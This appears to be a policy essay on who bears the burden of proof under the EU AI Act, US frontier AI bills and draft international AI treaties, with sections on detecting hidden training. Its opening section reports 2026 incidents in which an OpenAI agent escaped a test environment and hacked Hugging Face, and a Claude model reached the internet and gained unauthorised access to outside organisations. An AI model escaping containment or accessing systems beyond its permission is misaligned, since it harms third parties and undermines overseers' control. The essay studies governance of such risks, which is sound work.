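
The Act does not apply to some research. One exemption covers systems and models built solely for scientific research and development. A broader one covers research, testing and development before a developer puts a system on the market or into service. The broader exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, as *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* explains, but the line between laboratory and real-world work is often blurred.

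Two incidents in the summer of 2026 put that line in dispute. OpenAI disclosed in July that an AI agent (a system that carries out tasks on its own) had escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. On 2 August, only days after the OpenAI incident, the Commission gained powers to investigate providers of general-purpose models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*.

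Both companies voluntarily gave documents to the Commission's AI Office. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews report that the office found these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. The Euronews report, *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from testing. In a speech on 14 October, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the requests dealt with security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used.

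The Commission was preparing formal investigations by early December, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open that month or be delayed until January, and could lead to fines of up to 3 per cent of a company's yearly sales. A spokesperson said the Commission had so far only requested information and was still assessing the replies.

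The argument against the Commission is that both incidents happened during testing, which some lawyers say the research exemption puts outside the Act. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Other parts of the Act give this some support. The duty to assess systemic risks extends to risks that stem from a model's development, and a provider may have to notify the Commission before it finishes training. Neither rule would make much sense if the Act covered nothing that happened before release. The Commission's case would be stronger if the escaped models, or close versions of them, were already on sale.

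The Commission could also argue that an agent is operating in the real world when it breaks into another company's computers. That argument seems weaker, because the rule on real-world testing is about tests that a developer chooses to run outside the laboratory, and neither company has said it planned an attack on outsiders.

The burden of proof has played little part so far, as in the dispute over Brazil's tyres. The companies disclosed the main facts, and the disagreement is about what the exemption covers. But the burden could decide a case in which a developer called a project research and the Commission suspected that it was already using the model commercially. The exemption does not require a developer to register its research or write down in advance why it qualifies, although Article 6 has such requirements for listed uses. In practice, the developer is the first to judge whether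 its own research qualifies, as Japan was when it issued its own whaling permits.

Exempting all activity before release works for products that can do little harm until someone buys them, but it works less well for AI agents, which can harm outsiders during a test. A treaty could exempt research only while the model stays inside a secure environment, and require the developer to show that the environment is secure before the test begins.

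### The American proposals

Three proposals to regulate the most advanced models were before members of the US Congress in early December 2026. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and that none would override stronger state laws. Anthropic had also circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) describes the bill.

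| Proposal | What has to happen before the government can stop a model | Other features |
|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Nothing, because the developer may not release an advanced model without approval | Closest to a permit system |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The government must decide that the model is dangerous | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for models' unintended actions against third parties |
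| FRONTIER Act, autumn revision (Representative Lori Trahan) | The government must decide that the model is dangerous | No binding federal safety standards |
| Anthropic's bill | The government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk | Would override some state laws |

Schiff's bill would require approval before release, so a model would stay unreleased if the regulator did nothing, whereas under the others the developer could go ahead. But a duty to wait does not determine who must prove what, as American merger law shows. Doubt would count against release only if the developer had to show that a model was safe before the regulator could approve it.

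Deadlines matter for the same reason. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticises a framework under which CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, must evaluate models before release but cannot block them. If the centre misses its deadline, the developer may release the model anyway, so the rule depends on the centre having enough staff to finish on time. Suppose companies wanted to release six models in a period when the centre could finish only four evaluations. Two models would be released without a finished evaluation. Under an approval rule with no deadline, those two would have to wait, so the shortage of evaluators would delay their developers. This delay is the main practical objection to pre-release approval, and Congress could reduce it by giving the regulator enough money and staff.

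Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives in July as a bipartisan bill, with Trahan's support. It was meant to give the federal government oversight of the development and deployment of advanced AI. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, lists its provisions as transparency rules, independent audits, incident reports, an emergency power for the government and limits on state law. The post describes the bill as "a visibility bill at heart", though one with a serious threat behind it. Audits and reports require a developer to produce evidence, but not to prove that its model is safe.

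Supporters wanted a single national rule. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Rep. Obernolte's office, Representative Scott Peters praises the bill's "clear, uniform transparency, and safety standards" as better than fifty different state laws. LawAI, a legal research group, had opposed an earlier bill by the same two sponsors as written, but said it would be an excellent first step with somewhat stronger federal powers and less interference with state law. Trahan's autumn revision meets the request on state law, since it would leave stronger state laws in place. But without binding federal standards, a regulator would have to show that the particular model was dangerous, rather than simply that the developer had broken a standard.

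Anthropic's bill would place the heaviest burden on the government, which would have to convince a court before it could block a model. This would protect developers from officials who act on weak evidence or for political reasons. The test is less severe than it may seem because it uses the word "risk". In principle, the government could win by proving a real chance of catastrophe, without proving that one was likely.

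"Imminent" harm is harder to prove than catastrophic harm. A model might give a small group most of what it needed to build a biological weapon, but the group could take two years to do it. The harm would be catastrophic but not imminent, and by the time it was imminent, blocking the model might achieve nothing. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. They also had reason to worry about who would do the testing, because evaluators would need no licence. Anthropic said the bill's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that it would rewrite that wording.

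The SAFE AI Act draft would instead improve the government's access to evidence. Evaluators working inside a company could see tests and records that outsiders would have to request, so the government could more easily bear the burden of showing that a model was dangerous. The draft would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, a long time in a field where companies release new models every few weeks.

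Evaluators inside the companies might also have noticed the summer's two escapes as they happened. A rule that applies only at release, such as the approval requirement in Schiff's bill, would not by itself have covered either test.

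## What do draft AI treaties presume, approve and list as allowed?

The most detailed draft AI treaty bans the largest training runs and requires advance approval for medium-sized ones. It presumes that anyone who breaks these limits is trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) wrote the draft for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They think superintelligence could cause human extinction and want to halt its development until it is safe, possibly for decades. They acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. Other proposals specify less in the text and leave more to safety institutes or later negotiations.

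Two bodies would run MIRI's agreement. An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would decide by consensus. A technical body would coordinate inspections, propose changes to the thresholds and keep the list of approved training techniques, but either Council member could veto its decisions.

### The limits and the reasons for them

| Activity | What the draft requires | Result if doubt remains |
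|---|---|---|
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval | The run may go ahead |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | A report to the technical body, then written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors | The run may not start |
| Training with more than 10^24 FLOP, or retraining an existing model with more than 10^23 | A carve-out from the technical body | The ban applies |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip | Continuous monitoring at a declared site | The owner must switch the chips off |
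| Selling AI chips to another member | Approval, which the draft presumes | The sale will probably go ahead |
| Selling AI chips to a non-member | Approval, with a presumption of refusal | The sale will probably not go ahead |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. They chose to cap FLOP instead because it is relatively easy to measure and a numerical cap leaves less room for arguments about wording. Sixteen H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. Hobbyists are therefore unlikely to cross the lower threshold by accident, and a group with a few hidden chips would struggle to reach the upper one.

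The upper threshold, which between 50 and 100 models had already passed by mid-2025, is a tenth of the level at which EU law presumes systemic risk. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* justifies the choice by citing fundamental uncertainty about how much computing power is dangerous. Critics can object that people already use much larger models without catastrophe. Scher and colleagues answer that governments have to halt development before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards they would also need to control how people use it.

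The lower limit for retraining covers existing models. Many are free to download, so a treaty can't stop people from using them, but it can forbid major changes. A company that retrained a very large model with 10^24 FLOP could avoid the EU's duties for providers, but it would use ten times the compute this limit allows.

The technical body can grant carve-outs for activities that its director considers safe, such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out can allow a run above 10^24 FLOP under supervision, or create a presumption of approval for a smaller one. A developer who wants a medical carve-out presumably has to show that the model is for medicine, but the draft sets no standard of proof.

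### Permission from two governments

Before a medium-sized run can start, the developer's state must send the technical body an estimate of the run's FLOP and give it access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors must then approve the run in writing at the site. The technical body can refuse the run if it doesn't get enough access. Even if the access is sufficient, either inspector "may withhold approval or require modifications", and the draft sets no deadline for the inspectors' decision and doesn't require them to give reasons.

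A party that meets its burden of proof normally wins. Here, a developer could answer every question and still be refused, so the rule is partly a veto. For example, American inspectors might reject a Chinese company's run to protect a competitor. China could retaliate against American runs, which gives both governments some reason to be fair to each other. A Canadian university has no such protection, and its code and data would be open to a body that shares everything it receives with the American and Chinese governments.

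The inspectors must also check that the code uses only techniques on a whitelist. Like the London Protocol's list of materials, this is a reverse list, so any new technique is forbidden in these runs until the technical body adds it. The list is workable because it names methods, which inspectors can look for in the code. It also helps enforce the draft's separate limits on research, since an unfamiliar method in the code would be evidence that someone had done restricted work.

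But the whitelist does little to separate permitted from prohibited purposes. A model that repairs security holes and one that exploits them could use the same listed techniques. This matters less here than in a ban on cyberweapons, because the draft aims to stop models from becoming too capable, whatever their purpose. Scher and colleagues do suggest that the technical body could examine training data for especially dangerous goals, such as automating AI research.

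Whoever controls the whitelist has power over the industry. A company could lobby for the methods it already uses, and a government could keep a rival's better method off the list by calling it dangerous. The consensus rule makes it harder for one side to loosen the list alone, but it also makes it easy for one side to block an addition. Another member state may raise a concern, but the Executive Council would handle it, so the same two governments would be judging their own decision.

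### Presuming the worst about unauthorised training

Under Article II, if AI development breaks the training limits without authorisation, members must assume that it has "the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The draft provides no way to rebut this presumption, so a developer can only make its case before training. If a company trained, without first getting a carve-out, a medicine-design model using 2 × 10^24 FLOP, the presumption would apply even if the company later proved that the model could do nothing else.

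The presumption has serious consequences under Article XII, which allows a member with "credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence, in breach of the agreement, to take "Protective Actions". These include sabotage by hacking, seizing chips and, as a last resort, military strikes on data centres. The attacking state would normally need evidence of what the developer intended, but under the presumption, credible evidence of a large unauthorised run may be enough. The action must still be necessary and proportionate.

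Scher and colleagues argue that a single superintelligence built anywhere could be fatal for everyone, and that stating the threat of force openly makes it a better deterrent. They also set a fast timetable for disputes, hoping that states will wait for a ruling before using force. An accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain.

The attacker could defend a Protective Action after the fact, when the Executive Council reviewed it. But if the Council needs consensus to find an action unjustified, the United States or China could apparently block a ruling against itself. Article XII also covers states that never joined, although a treaty cannot normally take away an outsider's rights. In the Oil Platforms case, the International Court of Justice treated necessity in self-defence as an objective question for judges. A non-member whose data centre had been bombed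 could argue for the same test, and the attacker could not rely on a presumption that the non-member had never accepted.

### Chips that nobody can check

Under Article VII, if the technical body decides that the available methods cannot give enough assurance that chips are not doing prohibited work, the owner must switch them off, and inspectors must keep checking that they stay off. Uncertainty therefore counts against the owner, even one who has cooperated fully.

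Inspectors would have some physical evidence. With 2025 methods, training a model required chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one did. The technical body could therefore require slow connections between chips, which would let a company run finished models for its customers but make large-scale training impractical. The owner would not have to prove its intentions on this point, because the equipment would limit what it could do.

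The draft still has two weaknesses. It allows less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, so a military data centre might keep running on weaker evidence than a commercial one. Scher and colleagues concede that members may see this as unfair. They also designed the system to detect training, which is easier than detecting dangerous uses of an existing model. In August 2025 they thought it was not obvious that existing models could do research that would greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. Models have improved a lot since then, and slow cables would not stop a finished model from doing such research.

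### Research is free unless the draft describes it

The research rules in Article VIII start from the opposite position to the whitelist. They restrict only four described categories:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would greatly increase its abilities or reduce the computing power it needs;
- methods of spreading training across many places, or of evading the FLOP limits;
- advances in manufacturing chips for AI; and
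- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

All other research stays unrestricted, and the draft explicitly encourages application-specific work in fields such as drug discovery and climate modelling. The technical body's research division would decide which restricted work is banned and which may continue under monitoring. It could also change the categories, subject to the usual vetoes. New research that fits no category is legal until the division changes the categories to cover it.

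The draft does not specify who has to prove that a project falls within a category. Each state would punish offenders under its own law, so in most countries the prosecutor would presumably have to prove the offence. Researchers who are unsure could ask the research division for a ruling first.

The two approaches suit different kinds of activity. A medium-sized training run needs a substantial number of chips, so inspectors can find it and hold it until it is approved. Developing a new algorithm may take only a few people and ordinary computers. A ban on all unlisted research would also cover a huge amount of harmless science, which Scher and colleagues want to avoid. They call research bans "normally a bad idea". To enforce the narrower rule, they propose interviews, whistleblower protection and auditors inside high-risk organisations. They estimate that the top AI companies employ about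 5,000 researchers, few enough that tracking many of them is feasible.

The boundary is still hard to apply to dual-use research. Application-specific work is free only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities". A team looking for a cheaper way to train protein models might find a method that works for every kind of model. The team could not have known this when it started, and a prosecutor might be unable to prove that it did. The draft accounts for part of the problem by requiring each state to set up a secure way to report accidental discoveries.

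Some critics think the research ban could also slow AI safety work, because that work benefits from experiments on more capable models. Exceptions for safety evaluations would help, but only for projects that the technical body approved and neither government vetoed.

### What changed from the earlier version

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version of the draft, from the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book about superintelligence. It had the same FLOP limits and the same presumption about unauthorised training, but gave more power to an international agency and less to the two leading states.

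| | Earlier version | November 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Medium-sized training runs | The agency's silence for 30 days counts as approval | Both governments' inspectors must approve in writing |
| Whitelist of techniques | None | Required above 10^22 FLOP |
| Carve-outs | Two-thirds vote of the Executive Council | The technical body decides, subject to veto |
| Executive Council | 15 members, voting mostly by majority | The United States and China at first, deciding by consensus |
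| Inspecting a suspected secret site | Majority vote | Consensus |
| Restricted research | Any improvement to frontier methods, and all AI paradigms beyond machine learning | Only work that materially advances towards superintelligence or undermines verification |

The earlier approval rule favoured the developer if the agency did nothing. But the agency could extend the 30-day period as often as it liked, so the rule might have given the developer little more than a right to complain about delay. The later version makes training harder to start, but its research rules are narrower.

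The change in voting matters most if one of the leading states is under suspicion. Under the earlier version, China could have been outvoted in the 15-member council and forced to admit inspectors. Under the later version, either government could block an inspection of its own territory, however strong the evidence. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to compensate, and argue that each will want to check the other independently anyway. They also think an agreement that needs fewer consents will adapt faster. The drawback is that other members would be bound by any amendment the Council adopted, whereas the London Protocol lets a member opt out of changes to its list.

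### How quickly a FLOP limit goes out of date

As algorithms improve, developers need fewer FLOP to train an equally capable model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the requirement has fallen to a third each year. If it falls by a factor of *r* a year, a model that now needs 10^25 FLOP would fit under a 10^24 limit after log(10)/log(*r*) years, or about two years when *r* is 3. A later MIRI analysis, *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, suggests that the compute needed to match existing models may fall much faster. If *r* is 60, the model would fit under the limit in less than seven months.

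The research ban is meant to slow this progress, and the technical body can test new models to see whether the limits are still low enough. In an emergency, its director can tighten a limit immediately, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it. Either government can block that approval, so both must agree to any lasting change, whether it tightens a limit or loosens it. This protects the agreement from commercial pressure to loosen limits, but also makes it slow to respond to evidence that a limit is too strict.

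### Convincing a safety institute

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a Conditional AI Safety Treaty that would restrict models based on what experts find when testing them. National AI safety institutes would set a FLOP threshold above which developers would need audits of their models, security and management. Thresholds suggested in the proposals the paper reviews range from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP, a ten-thousandfold difference. Crossing the treaty's threshold would trigger audits rather than a ban, so an error in setting it would do less damage.

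The institutes would test models at intervals during training and "should be convinced" that each one does not pose an unacceptable risk. That seems to put the burden of proof on the developer. But states have to pause development only if the institutes "determine" that the risk is unacceptable, which seems to put the burden on the institutes. If the tests are inconclusive, the institutes would not be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but they would not have determined that it is unacceptable either. The drafters would have to decide which standard applies.

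The wording reflects a disagreement that Scholefield and colleagues describe. The researcher Luca Righetti assumes that governments will need to prove danger, and recommends tests that would persuade sceptics, such as a trial of whether AI helps non-experts to make a biological weapon. Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, who have drafted their own treaty proposals, want developers to produce "affirmative evidence of safety", as other high-risk industries do. They admit that the ideal evidence would be an explanation of how a system reaches its conclusions, which developers cannot currently give. The UK's institute has also acknowledged that its tests cannot certify a model as safe.

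If "convinced" meant certain, no large model could pass. Scholefield and colleagues offer the more practical option of letting institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument that the risk stays below a set level. American nuclear regulators, for instance, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year. Nobody can yet calculate a comparable figure for an AI model with much confidence.

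The treaty would cover both military and civilian models and, unlike some proposals, would not exempt an international research laboratory. But an institute may be able to examine sensitive models only in its own country, so other members would have to accept its results. The government that has to be convinced could then be the one with the most to gain from the model. International inspectors could check computing sites, but this would not give outsiders access to the model.

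### Who has to prove that the limits can end?

A treaty can put the burden of proof on developers while it is in force and on its supporters when it comes up for renewal. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines renewal, assuming that NATO countries and China have signed a treaty capping training FLOP. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If the parties could not agree on the conditions, they could extend the cap for two years or end it.

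The agreement is due to end after five years, so governments that wanted to keep the cap would apparently have to persuade the others to extend it. MIRI's draft has no end date, so the burden falls on those who want to relax the limits. Scher and colleagues suggest they might have to show, among other things, a record of solving AI safety problems over several years and a consensus among experts that the methods work.

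Finke would not let the new organisation decide alone, because some governments will think its conditions too strict and others too lax. Requiring every party to agree avoids that problem but gives each one a veto, so Finke suggests a smaller group of parties could decide instead. Both sides could also manipulate the conditions. Companies would work to satisfy the wording whether or not AI had become safe. If the condition were a period without serious AI incidents, someone who wanted to keep the cap could cause one.

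A government could also withdraw without proving that AI is safe. Finke would let it leave with four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred, such as a country outside the agreement catching up. The fastest construction of a major AI data centre also took about four months. MIRI's draft requires twelve months' notice, and the departing state must give up or disable its large chip clusters before leaving. These terms make withdrawal a much less useful way to avoid the burden of proof, but they could also discourage governments from joining.

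## How would each design handle the same AI project?

If the evidence about a large training run's purpose is evenly balanced, the run goes ahead under a conditional right or an after-the-fact defence, but under the defence the state that hosted it later loses the case. The run does not go ahead under a permit system or a rebuttable presumption. A small research project may go ahead under all four designs, because people outside the laboratory may never hear of it. Two hypothetical projects show why.

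### Two projects and one treaty

The first hypothetical project is a training run of 3 × 10^23 FLOP, which a company declares as a model for drug discovery. That is large for biology but realistic. *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, a survey of 1,196 models by the research group Epoch AI, gives a range of 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP for the models whose training compute it could estimate. One protein model from 2023 used about twice as much compute as the hypothetical run, according to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*. At the speeds that MIRI's draft treaty assumes, 480 H100 chips could finish the run in about a week.

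The company's code could also train a general-purpose model, which is normal too. NVIDIA's *bionemo-evo2*, a software package for training a model that generates DNA sequences, builds on Megatron-LM and NeMo2, which developers also use to train language models.

In the second project, a laboratory with eight H100s looks for cheaper ways to train models. The laboratory declares the work as safety research, explaining that cheaper training would let it build many small models and study how they learn to deceive. But anyone else could use the same methods to build a more capable model. Such work does not need many chips. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) examined 36 innovations behind two leading open models and found that a limit of eight H100s would still have allowed about half of them.

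Suppose a treaty forbids training general-purpose models with more than 10^23 FLOP, and also forbids research that makes such training cheaper. It allows medical models of any size and safety research. The four designs would apply these rules as follows:

- **After-the-fact defence:** a state lets the project proceed. If another member shows that the run was too large or that the research made training cheaper, the host state must prove that it was medical or safety work.
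- **Conditional right:** a state may approve medical and safety projects if it first writes an assessment that supports its decision. A challenger must show that the assessment is missing or inadequate.
- **Closed list with permits:** the list includes medical training and safety research, and the developer must satisfy a national authority before it starts.
- **Rebuttable presumption:** any run above 10^23 FLOP counts as general-purpose training, and may not start, until the developer proves otherwise.

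Under the SPS Agreement, the state that restricts trade holds the conditional right. Here the state that hosts the project holds it, so the developer benefits when there is doubt. If the treaty instead gave members a conditional right to withhold chips from suspicious projects, the state withholding them would benefit.

### The drug-discovery run

Suppose the company shows that its data consist of protein sequences and that it has a contract with a drug manufacturer. A rival state answers that the code is general-purpose and that the company also sells a chatbot. The decision-maker thinks a medical purpose and a general one are equally likely.

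| Design | Who acts first | What someone must show | Result on balanced evidence | Time to a decision | Who sees the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact defence | The company trains | The challenger shows the size of the run, then the host state shows its purpose | The host state loses, after the run | Probably years | The panel and probably the rival state |
| Conditional right | The host state assesses, then the company trains | The challenger shows that the assessment does not support the approval | The challenger loses if the assessment is sound | Probably years, if anyone challenges | The host state, and others to the extent that it must defend its assessment |
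| Closed list with permits | The company applies and waits | The company shows that the model is medical | No permit | As long as the authority takes, unless the treaty sets a deadline | The company's own government |
| Rebuttable presumption | The company notifies a regulator and waits | The regulator shows the planned size, then the company shows that the model is not general-purpose | The run does not start | As long as the regulator takes, unless the treaty sets a deadline | The regulator |

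The after-the-fact defence is too slow to stop this training run. Japan's challenge to Korea's food restrictions took about four years, including the appeal. The company could train its model in a week, sell it and replace it several times before a ruling.

Under the conditional right, the panel reviews the host state's assessment rather than deciding the project's purpose for itself. It could find the evidence about that purpose evenly balanced and still uphold the approval, as long as the assessment examined the data and explained its conclusion. But a host state that produced only a general paper on the benefits of AI for medicine would probably lose, as Europe did when its cancer studies did not cover hormone residues in meat.

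The permit system puts the heaviest burden on the company, but the company's own government decides whether to grant the permit. If that government wants a successful drug industry, it may see the evidence as favoring the company rather than as evenly balanced.

A different weakness of the presumption is that the company could avoid it by training a slightly weaker model with 9 × 10^22 FLOP. The company would also have to argue from its data, its design and the results of smaller models, because nobody can test the model before training.

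### The cheaper-training project

| Design | Who acts first | What someone must show | Result on balanced evidence | Time to a decision | Who sees the secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After-the-fact defence | The laboratory starts work | The challenger shows that the method makes general training cheaper, then the host state shows a safety purpose | The host state loses, perhaps after the method has spread | Probably years from when someone finds out | The panel and probably the rival state |
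| Conditional right | The host state assesses the research plan | The challenger shows that the assessment is missing or inadequate | The challenger loses if the assessment is sound | Probably years, if anyone challenges | The host state, and others to the extent that it must defend its assessment |
| Closed list with permits | The laboratory applies and waits | The laboratory shows that the work is safety research | No permit | As long as the authority takes, unless the treaty sets a deadline | The laboratory's own government |
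| Rebuttable presumption | The laboratory starts work | An accuser must prove a violation, because the runs are too small to trigger the presumption | The laboratory continues | No automatic review | Nobody, unless an accuser forces an inquiry |

The main difficulty is finding the project. According to Barnett, the experiments that introduced the transformer, the design behind most current language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. The presumption's trigger is 2,500 times higher, and one H100 could now do the same amount of computation in about eleven hours. Yet Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. A trigger low enough to cover such work would also cover a great deal of ordinary university research.

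A permit system legally covers the laboratory, but a laboratory that wants to hide its work will not apply for a permit. The after-the-fact defence has the same problem, since nobody can challenge a project they don't know about.

Once someone has found the project, experts can fairly easily settle the disputed point of whether its method makes training more efficient by training models with and without it. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) did this with small language models in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* and measured combined gains equivalent to having up to 3.5 times as much compute. The other disputed point, whether the laboratory wanted such gains for safety, is much harder to establish. A presumption could therefore be based on the measured gain instead of the size of the run, although the method would already exist by then.

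Small laboratories may matter less in future. Barnett found that the compute used to develop innovations grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. If such trends continue, the typical innovation in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s, which inspectors could find much more easily.

### What could a state or company prove?

Inspectors can already tell fairly reliably whether a chip is training a model or doing something else, such as running a finished one. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used NVIDIA chips' own readings, including power, temperature and memory use. Their software was right 98.2 per cent of the time across nine types of chip, without access to the code, data or model. On the hardest disguises it had not seen before, accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 per cent.

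An operator could also fake readings from its own chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cable of an H200, a more recent chip. Their method distinguished between training, running a finished model and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training stands out partly because the current dips briefly whenever the chip updates the model's internal numbers. Operators could try to disguise training, but the disguises Gargiulo and Kulp tested slowed it by 28 to 69 per cent. They tested only one chip, so it is not yet known how well the method works on others.

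A third method checks the chip against the operator's declaration. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the chip's supply current during declared work, then flagged any current that looked different from that recording. The check caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within declared work, typically within three seconds. But an operator could defeat it by secretly training while inspectors made the recording. Adding 18 five-second samples of training to 340 samples of declared work made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and no alarm warned of the problem.

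An alarm from even a good detector does not prove a violation by itself. Rahman and Tajdari's software caught about 99 per cent of training runs but wrongly flagged about 3 per cent of other work. Suppose inspectors checked 1,000 sites, ten of which were secretly training. They could expect about ten correct alarms and 30 false ones, so an alarm would be right only a quarter of the time. It would not meet a more-likely-than-not standard, but it would be a good reason to require an explanation from the operator. In legal terms, an alarm could shift the burden of production without shifting the burden of persuasion.

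None of this helps much with the drug-discovery run, because the company admits that it is training a model. The dispute is about what kind of model, and the data is probably the best evidence. NVIDIA's DNA software takes a file that lists the datasets and how much weight each one gets. The example in its documentation lists collections of DNA sequences and no ordinary text. A developer could change that list and keep much of the same code.

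Inspectors would have to check that the company used the data it declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests rerunning parts of the training to see whether the results match. Inspectors could also trace samples to public databases, compare the data's statistical patterns with those of genuine protein data, or have another AI model search for hidden material. Each check has gaps. For example, a company could disguise data so that inspectors misunderstood the task, or tamper with a supposedly independent source.

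Tests of the finished model would show whether it can do things a drug-discovery model should not be able to do, such as write software. They would reveal less about what it could do after retraining, which is common in biology. Epoch AI found that developers had made about one in five models in its survey by retraining an existing one. Proving that a model has a narrow purpose would also not prove that it is safe, because a model that passed as purely medical might still help someone design a toxin.

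For the small laboratory, the best evidence would probably come from people. Baker and colleagues warn that whistleblower schemes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices. A large project may employ hundreds of people, any of whom could report it, but a laboratory with eight chips may have only a handful of staff. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025) calls verifying a research ban one of the weak points of MIRI's plan.

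Many of these methods are also far from ready. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that the vast majority of the approaches it covers still need years of research. Some of the experiments described above are more recent, but they were mostly laboratory tests on small numbers of chips. Until inspectors can use such methods at scale, disputes about purpose will often end without clear evidence.

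### Can a company prove its case and keep its secrets?

A company that hands over its code, data and model reveals most of what makes it competitive. Baker and colleagues propose running the checks inside a secure computer that both sides have inspected. The computer would take in the company's files and output only a short answer, such as "pass" or "fail". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a similar aim of confirming what a chip did without direct access to a customer's code or data.

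This suits a permit or a presumption better than a trial, because a regulator can agree in advance to accept a particular test. A panel deciding what a project was for will want reasons, and the other side will want to question them. The secure computer could release more detail, but even a few kilobytes might reveal a valuable algorithm.

The parties can also gather more evidence before anyone relies on the burden of proof. If a finding is ambiguous, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious site, then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, inspectors could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the inquiry. If an operator refuses to cooperate, a treaty could presume that it has broken the rules, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation.

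### How many blocked runs is one escape worth?

A hypothetical example shows what drafters gain and lose by making operators prove their innocence. Suppose operators plan 1,000 training runs, ten of which are prohibited. If challengers must prove violations, suppose they would prove four, miss six, and block no legitimate runs. If operators must prove innocence, suppose two prohibited runs would pass and 99 of the 990 legitimate runs would fail.

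The second rule prevents four escapes but wrongly blocks 99 runs. It is better only if one escape does more harm than about 25 wrongly blocked runs (99 ÷ 4). This comparison applies the error-cost rule to a whole group of projects.

All these numbers are invented, so the table shows how the answer changes with them. Each row changes the listed assumption and keeps the original rates for everything else.

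| Assumption | Escapes prevented | Legitimate runs blocked | An escape must cost more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 4 | 99 | 25 blocked runs |
| Only 1 per cent of legitimate runs fail | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| Challengers can prove 7 of the 10 violations | 1 | 99 | 99 |
| Only 1 run in 1,000 is prohibited | 0.4 | 100 | 250 |
| 100 runs in 1,000 are prohibited | 40 | 90 | 2.3 |
| Three of the challengers' four successes come too late to matter | 7 | 99 | 14 |
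| The operators' burden covers only 50 suspicious runs, including 8 of the 10 prohibited ones | 3.2 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The share of prohibited runs makes a very large difference, and the last row shows how much drafters could gain by applying the burden to a narrower category. Size alone may not narrow the category well enough, because the drug-discovery run would be large whether or not its declared purpose was genuine.

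Better inspection can favour either rule. It helps challengers prove violations, which makes reversing the burden less necessary, but it also helps honest operators clear themselves. If challengers could prove seven of the ten violations and only 1 per cent of legitimate runs failed to be cleared, a missed violation would have to do more harm than about ten blocked runs to justify reversing the burden.

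Blocking a run may also only delay it. If a delay does a tenth as much harm as losing the run, an escape in the original example would have to be more than about 2.5 times as harmful as a lost run to justify blocking.

The calculation assumes that every operator asks for permission, which is reasonable for a run that needs hundreds of chips but not for the small laboratory. If laboratories with something to hide didn't apply, and nobody found them, reversing the burden would prevent no escapes. It would still block some honest laboratories, so it would be worse no matter how much more harm an escape does than a blocked project.

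### Is a reversed burden just a ban?

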